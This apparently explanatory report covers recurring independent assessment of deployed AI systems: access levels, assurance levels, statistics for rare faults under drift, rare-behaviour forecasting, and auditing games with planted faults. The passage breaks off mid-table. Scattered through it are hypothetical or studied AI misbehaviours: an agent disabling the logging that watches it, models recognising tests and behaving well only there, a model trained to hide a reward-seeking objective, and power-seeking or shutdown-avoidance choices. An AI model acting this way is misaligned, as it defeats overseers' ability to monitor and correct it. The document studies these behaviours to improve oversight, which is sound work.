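# Ongoing Independent Assessment of Deployed AI Systems and the Evidence It Can Produce

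## What ongoing independent assessment is and what it is meant to find out

In ongoing independent assessment, people outside an AI company repeatedly examine systems the company has already released. Customers, regulators, insurers and the public want to know how far they can rely on a company's account of its own product, and whether that account still holds months after release. Other industries have long had similar arrangements, such as audits of listed companies' books and independent laboratory tests of consumer goods, but the practice is new in AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed outside assessment of "frontier" AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) as of December 2025. They found that most assessments were one-off and that most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user.

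These assessors examine deployed systems, which are more than models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a model as the trained neural network and a system as an application built on that model, with an interface, data sources and safety filters. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. A deployed system is a model in use together with its instructions, tools, memory and safeguards. It counts as deployed even if only the company's own staff use it, which matters because a developer may keep its most dangerous systems in-house.

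Assessment is independent when the assessors neither work for the developer nor depend on it for the result. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use a looser definition that counts anyone outside the team that designed, built and deployed the system as a third party. Read literally, this includes the developer's other employees. Brundage and colleagues exclude internal audit departments. They are also concerned that an auditor may suspect its next contract depends on its findings, even when its current fee does not. Assessment is recurring when assessors repeat it at intervals or run it continuously, rather than testing only once before release.

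### Testing, auditing and monitoring

Suppose an airline lets a chatbot handle refunds and tells customers that a member of staff approves every refund above $500. A tester sends the chatbot a thousand invented refund requests, some of them dishonest, and counts its mistakes. An auditor looks for evidence that the airline keeps its promise by checking the settings that route large refunds to staff, reviewing a sample of past cases, and talking to the people who are supposed to approve them. Someone who monitors the chatbot watches real traffic week after week and raises an alarm when the number of wrongly paid refunds starts to rise.

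Any of the three can give a good result while something is wrong. The approval rule may work perfectly while the chatbot denies customers small refunds they are owed. A good test score in March is weak evidence of how the chatbot will behave in June. Monitoring will show that bad refunds are increasing but may not show why.

Monitoring can also check several different things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adopts six from the US standards agency NIST. For the airline, monitoring would check whether the chatbot still answers correctly, whether the servers and logs around it work, whether customers trust it too much, whether attackers can trick it, whether it obeys the law, and how it affects travellers as a whole.

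The vocabulary is not settled. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as a broad term that covers evaluation, which measures some property of a system or company, and verification, which confirms a specific claim. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party. Kim and colleagues use "audit" in a narrower sense borrowed from accounting, to mean an examination of outcomes, usually after deployment and usually to find faults. They use "assurance" for work that also examines the processes behind those outcomes and continues throughout a system's life. By their definitions, most of the auditing that Brundage and colleagues propose would be assurance.

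### Four questions about one behaviour

An AI agent might write software inside a company while another program logs everything the agent does. An assessor worried that the agent will switch off the logging can ask four separate questions about that risk.

- **Capability:** could the agent disable the logging if someone equipped it well and told it to?
- **Propensity:** does it tend to do so when the logging gets in the way of a task and nobody has mentioned the subject?
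- **Prevalence:** in how many of every 100,000 real sessions does it happen?
- **Safeguards:** when the agent tries, does a permission check stop it, or an alert reach a person in time?

Hurel and colleagues list capability, propensity and safeguard tests among the things outside evaluators do, along with studies of how much a model helps a malicious person. They do not list measuring prevalence, which requires records of real use that outsiders rarely have.

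A little arithmetic shows how the answers come apart. The rate at which the agent actually succeeds in disabling the log is roughly a product:

*share of sessions that offer the opportunity × chance that the agent takes it × chance that the safeguards fail*

Suppose the agent has an opportunity to turn off logging in one session in 10,000, it tries to do so once in every 1,000 opportunities, and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. It then succeeds about once in 100 million sessions. If the company adds a feature that creates the opportunity in one session in 100, the rate rises a hundredfold, to one in a million, though the model and its safeguards have not changed. A propensity test alone could not have revealed this increase. Its result also applies to real work only if the agent behaves the same way in the test and at work, which becomes doubtful once a model can recognise a test.

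Capability is hard to infer from behaviour for a different reason. A system that fails to produce working attack code, for example, may lack the skill, may have been trained to refuse, or may have had its answer blocked by a filter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the guardrails on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model look harmless even if it would be dangerous once someone bypassed them.

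Judging a model on its own can overstate or understate the risk of the deployed system. Brundage and colleagues note that strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities and tendencies. They also note that a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may help with the same harm when a program chains many of its steps together.

If a system cannot do something, it will never do it, with or without safeguards, so this one finding about ability also answers the question about behavior. But showing convincingly that a system cannot do something takes a lot of work, because the conclusion is only as reliable as the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the system's full ability.

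### Why release does not end the uncertainty

The most common problem is what Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". A model's behaviour can change while the model stays fixed, because behaviour also depends on the standing instructions, the filters, the tools, the memory, the databases it searches, and the rules that route requests between models. A developer can change any of these overnight, for all users or for some, without announcing it. Companies often update their systems without letting outside assessors examine them again. The version that assessors see before release may also differ from the one users get. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change considerably during a test period of 20 business days.

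Users also change. Vadlamani and colleagues describe people adapting to a system's outputs, which alters the inputs it receives, and finding uses that no one planned for. Their example is Tay, the chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. They also observe that teachers writing lesson plans and programmers writing code use the same model so differently that one overall score describes neither group well. When people in a new profession start using a system, it can therefore behave in ways its earlier average scores did not predict.

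Some behaviour is too rare to turn up in testing. Charnock and colleagues say that sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 similar conversations has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce the same fault about ten times daily, even if the system had not changed since testing.

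Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become outdated within days or weeks, so they propose matching the frequency of assessment to the rate of change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. Each finding would list the version and settings it is based on and would lapse when those changed materially. However, the field has no agreed measure of how large a change must be to count as material, and too strict a rule would void certificates constantly.

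### Levels of access

What an assessor can learn depends heavily on the access the developer gives. With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each piece of text it produced, and sometimes lets the assessor train the model further on their own examples. White-box access gives full access to the model's internal workings, including the activity inside the network as it computes.

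Each step allows methods that the one before does not. With the probabilities, an assessor can estimate directly how likely an answer is, while a black-box tester has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Further training can reveal abilities and habits that ordinary questions do not. With white-box access, assessors can look for internal signs of behaviour such as lying, and can alter the network to expose behaviour that no prompt had triggered.

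Papers use the labels "black-box" and "grey-box" inconsistently. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Charnock and colleagues count seeing that raw reasoning as black-box access. Hurel and colleagues place it in the grey-box tier. Brundage and colleagues define it as grey-box in their glossary but list it under black-box access in their lowest grade of audit. A list of what the developer provided is therefore more informative than the label.

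Assessors also need information beyond access to the model. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds that a developer can share: the training data, the deployment settings, the company's own test results, and details of the safeguards. A breakdown of the training data gives some indication of which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The model's standing instructions can show whether it refuses a request because it is unable to help or because it was told to refuse. Brundage and colleagues add company records and interviews with staff, because an auditor needs to know what people did in practice as well as what the written policy was.

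Short deadlines also limit what outside evaluators can test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that failed.

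Developers have reasons to limit assessors' access. Even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and deeper access raises the risk of theft. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements can contain most of these risks.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits may reach the same verdict but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. The levels grade the confidence an audit can support, not the safety of the system.

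| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What can still escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between paper and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety records; sample logs; staff interviews | Problems in unsampled areas; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
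| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or person | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

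At AAL-1, the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability in the one system they examined.

AAL-2 adds evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They re-run a sample of the company's tests, compare written policy with what staff describe, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers get. These steps can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results.

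At AAL-3, the audit covers the whole company. Auditors track its computing power so they would notice a large undisclosed training run, follow major decisions as managers make them, and use automated monitoring to detect drift. Someone other than the company must pay the auditors.

AAL-4 drops the assumption of good faith altogether. Its methods, which come partly from arms control, include several audit teams that share no dependencies, inspections of physical hardware, and bounties for whistleblowers. It is intended for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

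Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They said AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

The scheme is a reasoned proposal. Its lists of what each level can detect rest on expert judgement and analogy with other industries, not measured detection rates, and some of its many co-authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment. Under the scheme, AAL-1, the highest level the field had achieved when it was written, covers a system at a single point in time. AAL-2 includes a little monitoring, and fully continuous assessment starts only at AAL-3.

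### Who does the work, and what brings them in

A few specialist organisations do much of the deeper testing. METR, a nonprofit, measures how far AI can carry out substantial tasks on its own. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Governments have also built institutes. Hurel and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Academics and civil society groups mostly work from outside with black-box access. Accounting firms, law firms and security testers could conduct audits commercially, but that trade has barely begun.

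Most independent assessors get access through agreements with developers rather than through law. Developers choose to take part and negotiate each confidential contract separately, and Anthropic and OpenAI now also let selected assessors work inside the company. The European code of practice is somewhat firmer because it commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources".

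Legal requirements for independent assessment are arriving slowly. New York City already requires audits of automated hiring tools. Illinois is the first American state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and the annual audits become compulsory on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 813 instead creates what the California State Senate calls a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations from January 2027. A companion law sets up a state register and bars unregistered auditors from operating, according to the advocacy group Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

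Under the Illinois duty, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes it, auditors confirm only that a company has complied with its own published safety framework. A company could comply fully with a weak framework while all four questions about its systems remained unanswered. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, but that no state body has an explicit right to read it.

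## What a limited number of observations can show about future behaviour

An outside assessor who finds no trace of a fault in a sample of a chatbot's conversations has learned something about how common that fault can be. In simple cases, the assessor can work out how much with a line of algebra.

Let p be the chance that a behaviour appears in any one conversation. A single conversation misses it with probability 1 − p. If conversations do not affect one another, the chance that n of them all miss it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of seeing the behaviour is whatever remains:

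*chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose the assessor has read n conversations and found no instance of the behaviour. By convention, assessors rule out any rate that would have produced at least one instance with a probability of 95 per cent or more. The borderline rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

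If a behaviour does not appear in 100,000 conversations, the upper bound on its rate is 3 per 100,000, or 0.003 per cent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, worked with a sample of about that size at OpenAI and report that a behaviour with a true rate of roughly 0.003 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A one-in-a-million behaviour has only a 9.5 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. The assessor would need three million conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

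*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent figure means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that this system is 95 per cent likely to be below the bound, because that conclusion requires a starting belief about the system as well as a sample.

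The formula is also valid only if reviewers notice the behaviour whenever it occurs. If they miss half the cases, the bound doubles to 6 per 100,000.

### How drift undermines the calculation

The sample has to resemble the use the assessor wants to predict. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. At the time, nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

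Suppose a fault appears in one of every 1,000 sessions in which an AI system writes and runs code, and never in ordinary chat. While coding makes up 1 per cent of traffic, the overall rate is one in 100,000, and a sample of 100,000 sessions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example. The assessor would then use the rule of three to report an upper bound of 3 per 100,000. If coding later grows to a fifth of traffic, the true rate rises to 20 per 100,000, though the model is the same. The sample included about 1,000 coding sessions, so a separate bound for coding would have been 3 per 1,000, which is much higher but would still hold after the change in traffic.

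Sheahan and Carroll used public chats from 2023 and 2024 to estimate how often recent OpenAI models misbehave. Their errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agentic work than for the rest.

Conversations must also be independent, and often they are not. Many people reach a model through products whose makers attach the same instructions to every request. If 100,000 conversations come from 1,000 such products, and the fault depends on the wording of those instructions, the assessor has in effect examined only 1,000 cases and can say only that the fault affects at most about 3 products in 1,000. Updates also break independence, because one change to a shared filter can cause the same fault in thousands of conversations.

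The last requirement is that the system stays the same. An assessor who reads 25,000 clean conversations each quarter can pool them at the end of the year and report a bound of 3 per 100,000. But if the developer replaced the model at the start of the final quarter, only 25,000 of those conversations came from the current system, and the bound is 12 per 100,000. It seems wasteful to discard the earlier evidence when the change was small. Zhao and colleagues, who study self-driving cars, treat a major update or a move to another country as a change in the failure rate. They let old evidence count towards the new rate only as far as the assessor can justify a belief about how the two rates are related.

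Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

### What repetition adds

Repeating an assessment can supply more data, reveal that something has changed, or check an earlier forecast. These call for different designs.

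More data is the least interesting benefit of ongoing assessment, because four samples of 25,000 conversations from an unchanged system provide the same amount of evidence as one sample of 100,000.

Changes in rare behaviours are hard to detect because small counts are noisy. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations and an update doubles the rate. Samples of 100,000 before and after will contain about 10 and 20 cases, but chance alone commonly moves such counts by three or four in either direction. By the usual statistical standards, the assessor would fail to confirm the doubling about half the time. If the behaviour were ten times as common, a jump from about 100 cases to 200 would be easy to detect. Asking the same questions each time helps ensure that a different result reflects the system rather than the test, but a fixed set of questions will keep missing whatever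 it missed the first time.

Repeated assessments can also test the assessor's method. An assessor who predicts in March how often a behaviour will occur in June can check the prediction by counting the cases in June. Littlewood and Strigini describe software engineers doing this with models that predict program failures. No one model could be trusted for every program, so engineers ran several on the same failure record and gradually learned which predicted well. OpenAI has begun making similar forecasts by replaying past conversations through new models.

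A track record takes time to build. A method whose supposed 95 per cent upper bounds actually fail one time in five would still pass four quarterly checks 41 per cent of the time. If it forecast 20 unrelated behaviours at once, the chance that all 20 bounds would hold is about 1 per cent.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an assessor reviews a system every 90 days, each review catches a given fault 80 per cent of the time, and the fault appears at a random moment between reviews. The next review is on average 45 days away. One review in five misses the fault, which adds another 90 days, and one in five of those follow-up reviews misses it again. The expected number of misses is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so misses add 22.5 days on average. The total is 67.5 days, or about 68. In general:

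*average delay = interval × (1/catch rate − 1/2)*

If a review every 90 days caught every fault, it would take 45 days on average to find one. Monthly reviews that each catch 80 per cent of faults would take about 23 days. If quarterly reviews catch only 30 per cent, the average delay is 255 days, so a poor test can delay detection far more than infrequent reviews do. Averages also hide some long delays. When quarterly reviews catch 80 per cent of faults, 4 per cent of faults get past two reviews and last at least 90 days, usually much longer.

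For very rare faults, the number of conversations read matters far more than how often they are sampled. A quarterly sample of 100,000 conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing a one-in-a-million fault, so finding one takes about 900 days on average. Reading 1,111 conversations every day, which gives the same total, would also take about 900 days. In that time, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce the fault about 9,000 times.

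All of these figures rest on the assumption that a fault missed at one review is as likely as any other to be found at the next. The 80 per cent could instead mean that reviews always catch four out of five kinds of fault and never catch the other kind. In that case, the assessor finds most faults after an average of 45 days and never finds the rest.

### A fault that hides from tests

How much a clean test result should reassure an assessor depends on how often a faulty system would also pass. Suppose an assessor thinks, before testing, that a system has a 10 per cent chance of having a particular hidden fault. Systems without the fault pass the test 99 per cent of the time.

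In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such systems, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound, and 891 of the sound ones pass the test. If a faulty system passes 95 per cent of the time, 95 of the 986 passes come from faulty systems. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 9.6 per cent. With a better test, which a faulty system passes only 30 per cent of the time, 30 of the 921 passes come from faulty systems, and a pass lowers the probability to about 3.3 per cent.

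Failures are more informative. Failing the weak test raises the probability of a fault from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent, and failing the better one raises it to about 89 per cent.

Repeating a weak test helps only if each run has a new chance of catching the fault. If a faulty system had a fresh 70 per cent chance of being caught on each run of the better test, two passes would reduce the probability that a system is faulty to about 1 per cent. But the 30 faulty systems may have passed because the test never includes the situation that triggers the fault. They would then pass every later run for the same reason, apart from occasional false alarms, which would remove sound and faulty systems in the same proportion. The probability would therefore stay at about 3.3 per cent however often the assessor repeated the test. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would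 cause the same problem.

A different test helps more, though probably less than one would hope. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar idea in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they will not fail together. Experiments showed a benefit, but it was much smaller than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

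Different assessors could easily miss the same faults. Suppose 10 per cent of systems are faulty, and two different tests each miss 30 per cent of the faulty systems but pass every sound one. If the misses are independent, a system that passes both tests has about a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. Now suppose half of all faults are easy to find and each test misses 5 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each test misses 55 per cent. Each test still misses 30 per cent on average, but the chance that a system passing both is faulty rises to about 1.7 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments in which someone plants a fault and counts how many auditors find it.

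### The limits on proving very high reliability

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in aircraft. Regulators commonly asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a single system meeting that standard would still have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

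If a program has run for a time t₀ without failure, an observer with no prior belief about it should put the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a chatbot that has had 100,000 conversations without failure has about a 1 per cent chance of completing the next ten million without one.

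Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so fixing faults as they are found still leaves the average time to the next failure much shorter than the total testing time. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

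Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, observing a single failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that the problem is even harder if the chance of failure changes over time, because testers must estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

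The argument reached a wider public through self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

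Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so the mileage required is much larger. Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars match human drivers. (For a one-in-a-million chatbot fault, the same precision would take 96 million conversations.) Showing reliably that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for that fleet. The human death rate also changes over time, and had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

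Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. They were more hopeful about events that happen more often, since 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles through March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That is strong evidence about serious crashes on the mapped city roads where the cars operate. For deaths alone, 220 million miles would fall short of the 275 million needed, even if nobody had died.

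How much a given number of miles can show depends on how common the event is. Waymo (2026) found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes and airbag crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. A typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A car no safer than a human would therefore have had about a 30 per cent chance of having none, so even a record of no such crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

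Chatbots accumulate trials much faster than cars do. A service with ten million conversations a day handles three million in about seven hours, so the number of trials need not be the obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noticed a similar shift in conventional software. Cheap simulation had made very long tests possible, and people now doubted whether the simulated environment and the means of judging each result could be trusted. Judging results is a serious difficulty with AI. A one-in-a-million fault would appear about three times in three million conversations, and grading software that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would mix those three cases with 300 false alarms.

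Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence exists. Zhao and colleagues show how other evidence can shorten a test. An assessor rarely knows enough to say how likely every possible failure rate is, but may be able to defend one statement, such as being 90 per cent confident that the rate is below some target. The researchers' method uses the most pessimistic answer that any set of beliefs consistent with that statement would give.

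For a chatbot, this approach can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. Suppose an assessor has good grounds, before testing, for 90 per cent confidence that a fault occurs no more than once in a million conversations. About 26,000 conversations without the fault then justify 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3 per 100,000. The rule of three needs 100,000 for the same bound and supports only the weaker kind of confidence.

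Good grounds for confidence are hard to find. For cars, Zhao and colleagues look to simple safety mechanisms, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can check by conventional means. A permission check that prevents an AI agent from deleting files might play a similar role. A developer's good record provides weaker support than it seems to. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini give for an observer with no other information, ten successes in ten attempts leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next attempt will fail, even assuming the next product is much like the others.

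### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

The rule of three counts every conversation without a harmful answer equally. But some prompts that got a harmless answer came much closer to getting a harmful one than others did, and an assessor who can measure how close has more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds a forecasting method on this idea.

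Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal a thousand times and then a dangerous answer. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for each prompt in a test set, then extend the trend among the ten highest values to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. Engineers use much the same method to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

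Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a one-in-100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a one-in-ten chance. An assessor can predict dangerous answers this way without having seen one. The actual method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

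Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, used between 100 and 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared the forecast with the results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computing, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

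Across all these settings, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

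A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse by sampling whole answers and checking them for a key piece of information. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, but they concerned multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may differ from what it does in actual use.

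The method relies on assumptions about untested prompts instead of a huge sample. The test prompts must come from the same population as future ones, a condition that drift breaks. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their prompts after seeing what works. Their largest forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, while popular services handle billions of requests. The trend found in the test set must also continue beyond it. If a fault responds only to one secret phrase, every ordinary prompt might have a near-zero probability of triggering it, and the ten worst test prompts would not reveal the fault.

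Measuring the probabilities is difficult because seeing a one-in-10,000 answer by repetition takes thousands of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked once. With 10,000 answers sampled per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

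They then found a way to estimate these chances with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer to correct for the change. If the original model was a thousand times less likely than the altered version to write a particular answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from repeated sampling. An assessor would need white-box access to use this technique on a commercial model.

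Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in innocuous ways could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when people phrase the same request differently. Forecasts need a broad and current set of prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously during deployment and using the highest elicitation probability found so far to gauge how close the model is to misbehaving. To do this, an outside assessor would need a steady supply of recent user prompts, and either the model's output probabilities or the budget to sample each prompt hundreds of times.

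## Experiments that test auditors on AI models with known faults

Nobody can measure how often auditors miss faults or raise false alarms on an ordinary commercial model, because nobody has a complete list of its faults. Researchers therefore make faulty models themselves. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and often to deny it, then gives the model to auditors who do not know what the misbehaviour is. The researchers then compare the auditors' findings with the misbehaviour they trained. If they also give the auditors sound models, they can count false alarms.

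Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, and they call an exercise that tests auditors on such a model an "auditing game".

### The hidden-objective game of 2025

In the best-known auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to write whatever it predicted a reward model (a program that grades answers during training) would score highly, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams investigated without knowing the aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) attribute the result to access. Auditors who had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network) and its training data found the aim, while the team that could only send prompts and read replies did not.

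Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the aim by looking at which components became active.

The game is decent evidence that deep access can help, but poor evidence about which part of that access matters, because the teams given the weights also got the training data, only one team had neither, and teams differ in skill. The same people can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

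Researchers can repeat the game with AI agents as often as they like, because each agent starts afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to finding the aim. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate their ability.

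Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic needed "many" agents to do about as well. Either the agents tended to fail for the same reasons, or the pooling step threw away some correct answers.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives a formula for how many independent auditors a group is equivalent to. If the misses of n auditors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the total stays below two however many are added. The correlation is likely to be high when the auditors are copies of one model. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditor will also tend to share its target's blind spots when both come from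 the same model family.

### What access, queries and computing power each add

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure separately the resources that auditors usually receive together. Their auditors were small neural networks, called probes, each trained on labelled examples to do one audit task. The researchers varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (which stood for the auditor's computing power) and the probe's access to the target model. Access started with the model's answer alone, then expanded to include its numerical confidence and its internal layers, from the output back towards the input. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and looked for combinations that gave equally good audits, to see when one resource could replace another.

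The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and scored each probe by the average error of its estimates.

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query about one case with the model's answer to a different case. The developer chooses that case so that the verdict flips but the model's confidence looks about the same. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether the probe could distinguish genuine answers from substituted ones.

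The third task was to decide whether a large language model's reply was a lie. It used four openly available models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

For the second and third tasks, the score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

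| Task | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04–0.10, given a reasonably large probe | Cuts it by 0.02–0.10 |
| Substituted answers | Adds about 0.19 to the score in total | Help up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps |
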